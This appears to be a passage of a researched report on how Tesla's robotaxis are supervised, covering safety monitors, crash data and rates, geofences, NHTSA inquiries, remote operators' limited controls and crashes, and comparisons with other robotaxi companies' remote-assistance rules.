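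The monitor watched the road and supervised the car independently of the software, but had much less control over the car than an ordinary FSD driver. Low speeds limited the risk at first. When the service began using highways on 1 September 2025, Tesla moved monitors to the driver's seat, according to Electrek. It may have done so only for some trips, because eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* (2026) reported that most monitors were still in the passenger seat in April 2026.

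Rider videos give only a rough idea of how often monitors intervened, because a stop in an empty car, or with a rider who wasn't filming, would leave no public trace. In one video from June 2025, a robotaxi's tyre appeared to touch a parked car as it squeezed past. The rider wrote that the monitor then drove the car, but Futurism notes that the video doesn't show this. *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla's Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that NHTSA contacted Tesla the day after the launch about videos of unexpected driving.

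### Crashes with a monitor aboard

The crash reports are a better record, at least of the cases in which the monitor didn't prevent a collision. The 17 narratives that Tesla released in May 2026 run from July 2025 to March 2026, and a monitor was present in every one. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, reproduces them with the speed of the robotaxi:

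| What happened | Crashes | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the robotaxi | 8 | 0–6 mph |
| The driving software hit a stationary object | 5 | 1–18 mph |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 | 27 mph |
| A punctured tyre hit a kerb | 1 | 17 mph |
| A remote operator was driving | 2 | 8–9 mph |

In six of the eight crashes in the first row, the robotaxi was standing still, so a stop button would not have helped. A monitor with pedals could not have done much about most of them either.

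The five collisions with stationary objects reveal more about the monitors. The robotaxi hit a metal chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch sticking out into the street, an electricity pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. Speed wasn't the problem in most of them. The car hit the chain at 6 mph, and at that speed a monitor who takes one second to react can stop it in just over 3 metres. So the monitors either didn't notice these obstacles or expected the car to avoid them.

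Where the monitor sat may explain some of this. The car hit the tow truck with its left mirror, and a gap of a few centimetres on that side is hard to judge from the right-hand seat. In two of the other crashes the car was reversing. A monitor watching for red lights and pedestrians might miss hazards like these from either seat.

The most useful case for understanding the software is the one in which uneven pavement punctured a tyre. The car slowed and pulled over, and the tyre hit the corner of a kerb. Tesla wrote that the system "initiated a minimal risk condition maneuver". This is good evidence that the robotaxi software has a manoeuvre for reaching a safe state after a fault, but Tesla didn't explain whether the driving network carries it out or a separate program takes over.

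None of the 17 crashes caused a serious injury. The only person who went for medical treatment was a monitor, whose car was moving forward at 2 mph in a turning lane when an SUV hit it from behind. Tesla first reported this July 2025 crash as property damage only and added the injury five months later, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

### How often did monitored robotaxis crash?

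The most widely repeated figure is one crash every 57,000 miles. DSHR's Blog (2026) reproduces the calculation. Tesla's published data showed about 700,000 paid miles up to November 2025, which suggests about 800,000 by mid-January, and Tesla had reported 14 crashes by then. An earlier estimate in TechSpot was one crash every 62,500 miles, based on four crashes in about 250,000 miles.

Fourteen crashes are too few for a precise rate. Even if the mileage were exact, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash. The mileage is also uncertain. If "paid miles" leaves out driving without a rider, the estimate makes crashes look too frequent, because at least nine of the 17 crashes happened with no passengers in the car. If half of all driving was unpaid, the rate would be one crash every 114,000 miles.

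Comparisons with human drivers are even less reliable, because Tesla has to report minor incidents that few drivers would call the police about, such as a pedicab clipping the mirror of a stopped robotaxi. EVXL compares one reported robotaxi crash every 57,000 miles with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers.

Like Tesla's crash figures for FSD, the rate measures the software and its human supervisor together. If monitors prevented half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, the software alone would crash twice as often. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate the real share without knowing how often monitors stopped the car and what would have happened if they hadn't. Monitors may also raise the count, because they will notice a scraped mirror that might go unrecorded in an empty car.

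### Taking the monitors out

Tesla gave its first rides without a monitor on 22 January 2026. In early April, all but a handful of the roughly 50 robotaxis still carried a monitor, according to eWeek. On 5 June, iTech Post's *Tesla Launches Larger Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Austin as Autonomous Vehicles Grow* (2026) reported a wider unsupervised service in Austin. A few days later, the whole fleet had 59 vehicles in three Texas cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Musk had predicted "500 or more" around Austin alone by the end of 2025.

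By mid-August the monitors seem to have gone from Austin. The founder of Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows the fleet, told The Verge that the site had recorded only driverless trips there in the previous two weeks, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). DoNews' *特斯拉奥斯汀Robotaxi全面取消车内安全员* (2026), which DoNews labels as machine-written, reports 170 trips in 54 cars. Those trips probably weren't a random sample, but if they were, we could be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of all trips still had a monitor. DoNews also attributes part of the sudden change to corrections in the tracker's data.

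"Unsupervised" here means only that no employee is in the car. Staff may still be watching remotely or from a car following behind, and Tesla's mileage totals don't separate trips with that kind of supervision from trips without it.

### Crashes without monitors

The crash rate did not obviously jump after the monitors were removed. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's data from May to September, and nearly 2 million driverless miles through September. That is about one crash every 83,000 miles. Allowing for chance alone, the range is roughly 56,000 to 130,000 miles per crash, which overlaps most of the range for monitored cars.

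Motorhead argues that crashes have grown faster than mileage, since they rose from three a month in early summer to nine in August and six in September. Tesla's mileage announcements suggest the opposite. According to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, the company reported 380,000 driverless miles in late July and more than a million on 3 September. Combining them with Motorhead's figures gives these rough rates:

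| Period in 2026 | Driverless crashes | Driverless miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to late July | 9 | 380,000 | 42,000 |
| August | 9 | about 620,000 | 69,000 |
| September | 6 | somewhat under 1 million | about 160,000 |

The driverless cars appear to have crashed less often per mile as the service grew, but the dates don't match exactly, the counts are small, and later filings may add crashes to September.

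This doesn't show that the monitors were useless, because Tesla kept changing the software and the roads it served, and would presumably have removed monitors first where it expected the least trouble. A car with no monitor may also fail to detect minor contacts. In August 2026 a rider in Austin filmed a driverless robotaxi that crept forward, backed up, and then drove through a row of plastic posts with an audible thud before carrying on. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* sets this beside a recent claim by Tesla's head of AI that the service had an "impeccable safety record". A monitor with a finger on the button might have stopped the car when it first hesitated.

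In one of the driverless crashes, in Dallas in September, a robotaxi drove over a pothole near roadworks at about 29 mph. One of its two riders reportedly sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

### The Cybercab

A Model Y without a monitor still has a driver's seat, so an employee or a police officer can get in and move it. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, which removes that option too. Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs on the streets of Austin on 3 September 2026, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026). Elluswamy said anyone could ride.

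NHTSA opened an audit, AQ26002, the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) notes that the vehicles lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", including a brake pedal, a steering wheel and mirrors. Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal safety standard. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports that Tesla argues the rules on manual controls don't apply. NHTSA will consider how far the certification relies on that argument.

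The audit is about the Cybercab's certification, so its result won't show whether the software drives well. It matters for supervision because a brake pedal lets a person overrule the software. If Tesla is right that a car without a human driver doesn't need a brake pedal, federal standards won't require the company to replace it with another check on the software.

Cybercabs had eight reported crashes in about two months, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, while the two that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a test driver aboard. Tesla presumably fits temporary controls for such tests, which would explain why NHTSA used the words "permanently attached". A crash rate can't be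 calculated without the Cybercabs' mileage.

### Limits set outside the network

Tesla also restricts where and when its robotaxis operate. These limits are a simple kind of supervisory layer, because people set them and the driving network cannot change them.

The service area, or geofence, is the clearest example. In July 2025 Tesla expanded the Austin area into a shape that many people compared to a penis, and Musk joined in the joke. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla redrew the Houston area as a rocket in October 2026. Service in Houston had started in April with about 25 square miles, and Robotaxi Tracker counted 34 driverless Model Ys there in October. A network didn't choose these shapes. They also suggest that safety wasn't the only factor in deciding which streets to include, since the streets a network drives well are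 unlikely to form a recognizable picture.

Software can enforce such a boundary without analysing the road scene. It can check that the pick-up point and destination are inside the area, and plan a route that stays there. A rule against difficult junctions could work the same way, by removing them from the route planner's map. Tesla hasn't explained whether the car itself would stay inside the boundary if, for instance, roadworks forced a detour.

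A weather rule needs more judgement. Tesla can decline new rides when it rains, but if a storm starts during a ride, a person or the software must decide whether the car should finish the trip, slow down or pull over.

None of these limits can correct a mistake at a junction inside the area. The school-zone petition, for example, concerns streets where Tesla allows its robotaxis to drive. The limits also affect the crash rate, much as the monitors did, by keeping the cars on roads Tesla has chosen.

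### What NHTSA asked before the launch

Six weeks before the first ride, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), a letter dated 8 May 2025, asked Tesla how it would supervise the cars in real time, what staff in the car and elsewhere would do, and how much control remote staff would have. It also asked for the limits on time of day, weather, area and maximum speed, and whether each limit was mainly for safety.

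In one question, NHTSA asked Tesla for the system's "maximum control authority", including the speed, acceleration, braking and steering angle it can command. If Tesla caps any of these outside the driving network, a complete answer should include the caps.

NHTSA also asked Tesla to list the operating conditions that the software monitors and those that only staff monitor, along with the designed response when a condition goes outside its limit. Another question was what happens when poor visibility begins during a ride. If Tesla answered that an employee watches the forecast for rain, the car may have no weather rule of its own.

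The agency also asked for the current intervention rate, which is needed to estimate what the monitors prevented. It asked what evidence Tesla would require before running cars without real-time supervision, and for the names of the people who would decide.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 19 June, three days before the launch. NHTSA was still reviewing them on 20 June, according to Reuters' *Tesla wants US to withhold all answers on robotaxi deployment* (2025). The agency had no power to delay the launch until it finished. According to InsideEVs, Tesla's claim that all its answers were confidential blocks requests for them under the Freedom of Information Act.

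Bloomberg's *US Auto Safety Regulator Sought Tesla Robotaxi Ride Last Month* (2025) reports that NHTSA wrote again on 1 July to arrange a ride in Austin and to ask about the fleet's size, plans for a public launch and the use of remote operators. Tesla replied in meetings at the end of July, again in confidence. Claims Journal (2025) reports that NHTSA did not say whether its staff ever took the ride.

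## What can remote staff do to a Tesla robotaxi?

Tesla's remote staff can talk to a robotaxi's riders, advise the car, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it themselves at up to 10 mph. They can take the controls only when the car has stopped or is barely moving, so they can move a stuck robotaxi but can't steer a fast-moving one out of danger. Most of these details come from Tesla's letter of 26 March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, who had sent questions to seven self-driving companies that February.

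### From a conversation to the controls

Karen Steakley, a public policy director at Tesla, wrote in the letter that remote staff help only when the driving system or a rider requests help. Operators can't connect to a car at will. The requests form a queue, and Tesla's software assigns an operator to each car.

This greatly limits what they can do as a supervisory layer. A driving system that knows it is stuck will ask for help, but one that has mistaken a red light for a green one has no reason to. A rider might notice the mistake, but the car would be through the junction before anyone answered the call. (The letter covers only remote assistance operators, so Tesla may have other employees who watch the cars live.)

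When a rider asks for help, the operator can talk to them over two-way audio. When the driving system requests help, the operator can advise it or, if the situation requires it, change the car's trajectory. For instance, an operator could presumably direct a car waiting behind a parked lorry to go round it. Tesla gives no speed limit for this kind of help.

Operators can also send single commands to change the destination or a point along the route, lock or unlock the doors, reboot the car's systems, or move the car a short distance forwards or backwards at low speed. A reboot might clear a software fault, but the same driving network would start up again. Tesla's list doesn't include a command to stop the car, though the list may be incomplete.

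An operator takes direct control only after trying everything else. Tesla wants this option to move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or Tesla field staff.

### The safety envelope

An operator can take direct control only at 2 mph or less. If the driving system grants access, software then limits the car to 10 mph.

Tesla describes these limits as part of a "safety envelope" around all remote actions. Direct control must begin from a standstill, which is slightly stricter than the 2 mph limit Tesla gives elsewhere in the letter. The software limits speed and acceleration, and it checks connection quality and the health of the car's systems before accepting any command. It may also withhold some functions from the operator, depending on the car's situation.

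The 10 mph limit on remote driving is the clearest fixed constraint that Tesla has documented, but it applies only while a remote operator is driving. The robotaxi can go much faster once the network is driving again. The limit shows that Tesla can enforce a fixed cap somewhere between a source of commands and the wheels. It could work like the speed cap described earlier for FSD's profiles, with v_max set to 10 mph. Tesla has not disclosed whether the network's commands pass through the same code.

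The envelope also reverses the usual arrangement in runtime assurance, in which a trusted checker can take control away from the network. Here the driving system controls whether the human can take over. Operators log in with a hardware-based security check, but if an attacker got past it, the envelope should still prevent them from seizing a car on a motorway. That may be why Tesla describes the envelope in its answer about cybersecurity. The drawback is that a malfunctioning driving system might block access when a human is most needed. Tesla doesn't explain which part of the system controls access, or whether an operator can overrule it.

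None of the requirements Tesla lists is a check for obstacles. The envelope limits the speed at which an operator can hit something, but as far as the letter shows, it doesn't prevent collisions.

### What a delay of 0.3 seconds does

Video takes time to reach a remote operator, and the operator's commands take time to travel back to the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, cites research indicating that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

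Suppose the total delay is 0.3 seconds, and the operator, like the drivers in earlier examples, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. From the moment a hazard appears, the car needs a distance of

d = v(0.3 + 1.5) + v²/2a

| Speed | Distance covered during the delay | Total distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.3 metres | 1.7 metres |
| 10 mph | 1.3 metres | 9.3 metres |
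| 40 mph | 5.4 metres | 52 metres |

An operator who can see ten metres of clear road can just about drive safely at 10 mph. At 40 mph, the car travels more than its own length during the delay alone. A crash at that speed also involves 16 times as much kinetic energy, because energy grows with the square of speed.

The delay is still a small part of the 52 metres, so a faster connection wouldn't let remote staff act as emergency drivers. The queue is a bigger obstacle. If it took five seconds for the software to find an operator and for that person to understand the scene, a car at 40 mph would travel 89 metres before the operator acted. Tesla's 2 mph limit also prevents operators from taking the controls at that speed.

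### What Tesla left unanswered

Tesla didn't answer Markey's question about how often remote sessions happen and what share of them change the car's driving plan. It gave no figures for average or worst-case delay, and described no crash or near miss in which remote staff had played a part. It also didn't supply its internal policies, which Markey had requested partly to learn how many cars each operator handles. Tesla named two centres, in Austin and Palo Alto, but didn't say how many people work at either. It said some answers would reveal trade secrets.

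The missing policies should also cover what happens when a connection fails. Tesla checks the connection before the car accepts a command, but a mobile signal can drop while an operator is driving. The car then has to detect the lost connection and brake by itself, and at 10 mph it travels 4.5 metres every second until it starts braking.

Tesla disclosed more about the operators. They must have held a US driving licence for at least three years, and they face random drug and alcohol tests. A typical shift includes 7.5 hours of active work. Software monitors them for distraction, much as the cabin camera monitors an FSD driver. Tesla logs every remote action and audits a selection of sessions each week.

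### Five crashes under remote control

When Tesla sent the letter, remote operators had already crashed two of its robotaxis, though the public didn't learn of this until that May.

In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin stopped at the side of a street and wouldn't go forward, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), the remote operator accelerated, turned left, and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved* reports that the monitor had minor injuries but did not go to hospital.

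In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The operator took over and drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre. Engadget reports that neither car had passengers.

The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help getting out. While the operator was recovering it, the car went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph, causing minor damage.

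Lambert (2026) reported two more crashes on 15 October in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*. Motorhead considers Tesla at fault in all five. Tesla says that in four of them the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took control. It gave no reason for the takeover in the other.

The speeds in the first three crashes fit a 10 mph cap, though it isn't clear whether Tesla had set one by July 2025. A low cap would also explain why the damage was slight. But the cars hit a fence, a barricade and a stump, so either nothing in the car was checking the operator's path for obstacles or the check failed. Automatic emergency braking might have stopped the car before it hit the fence, but Tesla has not said whether it works during remote driving.

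Lambert points out that every remote takeover in the federal data ended in a collision. This is inevitable because the data consist of crash reports, which exclude takeovers that didn't end in a crash. Without the total number of takeovers, nobody outside Tesla can calculate how often they end in a collision.

The rate per mile could still be high. Suppose the three crashes since January were among the 24 driverless crashes that Motorhead counts, and remote staff drove one in every thousand of the nearly 2 million driverless miles. They would have crashed about once every 670 miles, compared with about once every 95,000 miles for the software. The share of miles is invented, and remote staff get the hardest places to drive, such as dead ends and roadworks. But they can't cover much ground at 10 mph, so even a few crashes are a lot for the distance they drive.

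These crashes are also easy to miss in the data. In all five reports, Tesla listed its automated driving system as "verified engaged", although a person was driving. In two, it didn't mark a remote operator in the driver field, so the operator appears only in the narrative. Those must be the two Austin crashes, since Electrek found that the Houston report was the first in which Tesla marked a remote operator in that field. Tesla's coding has therefore improved, but anyone using the older data to judge the driving network could easily blame it for a human's mistake.

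Two days after Electrek reported the Houston crash, Tesla's AI chief told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). A 2 mph bump against a stump may well not count as notable for safety, but it matters as evidence that the car couldn't get out of a dead end by itself.

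### What six other companies allow

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff steer and accelerate a car freely, even at low speed. The table draws on the companies' letters and on figures that some of them later gave Markey's office.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
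| Waymo | Advise; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest another path | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Aurora (lorries) | Advise | Not disclosed |

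The closest thing to Tesla's direct control is a Waymo tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026 Waymo wrote that it had never used the tool outside training. The tool would have been little use in a Houston dead end, but a person using it has far fewer ways to make a mistake than a Tesla operator, who can choose the steering and go five times as fast.

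A drawback of the other companies' approach is that if advice doesn't help, the car may have to stay where it is until someone arrives. Motional, for instance, may send field staff. A stationary car can block a road or be hit from behind, so moving it slowly by remote control could sometimes be safer than waiting.

Where staff only advise, the driving system checks their advice. At Motional, the car stops and sends a proposed plan. An agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. The driving system then rechecks the road and moves only if it finds the path safe. Aurora goes further by not relying on a human response for safety. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry should still be able to pull safely off the freeway.

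Markey's office doubts that this check always works. It cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The driving system was supposed to reject unsafe advice but didn't. Tesla's limits on direct control don't cover advice, so advice can be dangerous at full driving speed.

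Markey's office wrote that every company had promised its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla made no such promise in its letter, though it may have made one in later correspondence. In the letter, Tesla described limits on remote actions and a driving system that grants or refuses direct access, but did not say that the system evaluates each piece of advice.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. In partial defence, Waymo said its cars often request help as a precaution and resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. A raw count of requests could therefore mislead, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions changed the driving plan, and that figure wouldn't have the same problem. Motional did publish some useful figures. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and the share has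 since fallen to about 6%. Motional also stated that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss.

Markey's other main findings concern Waymo. About half of its remote agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Markey's office argues that the distance adds a dangerous delay. The extra tenth of a second would matter for remote driving, but it matters much less for advice that takes an agent several seconds to give. The licences are a stronger point, since a person who has never had to learn American rules about school buses could misadvise a car that meets one. (The office did not establish where the assistant in the school-bus case worked.)

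Waymo also disclosed that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The same ratio for Tesla would be a good indication of how much its robotaxis depend on people.

Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, and argues that Tesla's five cases cast doubt on the company's claim to Level 4 automation, though they don't disprove it. Under the SAE definition, a Level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help. A car that parks safely in a dead end has done that, even if a remote driver then fetches it. But a car in what Tesla calls a "compromising position" may not be in a safe state. If it needs a remote driver to get out of a live lane, for example, it has relied on human help to reach safety. To tell these cases apart, a regulator would need to know where the cars were when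 the remote drivers took over.

### Rules, and cars without a steering wheel

No federal standards govern remote operations, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office. On 31 March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's practices and announced that he was working on a bill to set standards for where remote staff work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is allowed (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The bill would also require companies to report on their remote operations, which could reveal how often staff intervene.

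This information matters more for the Cybercab, because nobody can get into a stuck one and drive it away. Motorhead's newsletter includes a video of an Austin police officer talking to a Cybercab's remote operator. If the driving system blocks the operator's access, or the signal is too weak to pass Tesla's connection check, an officer may have to wait for Tesla to send someone.
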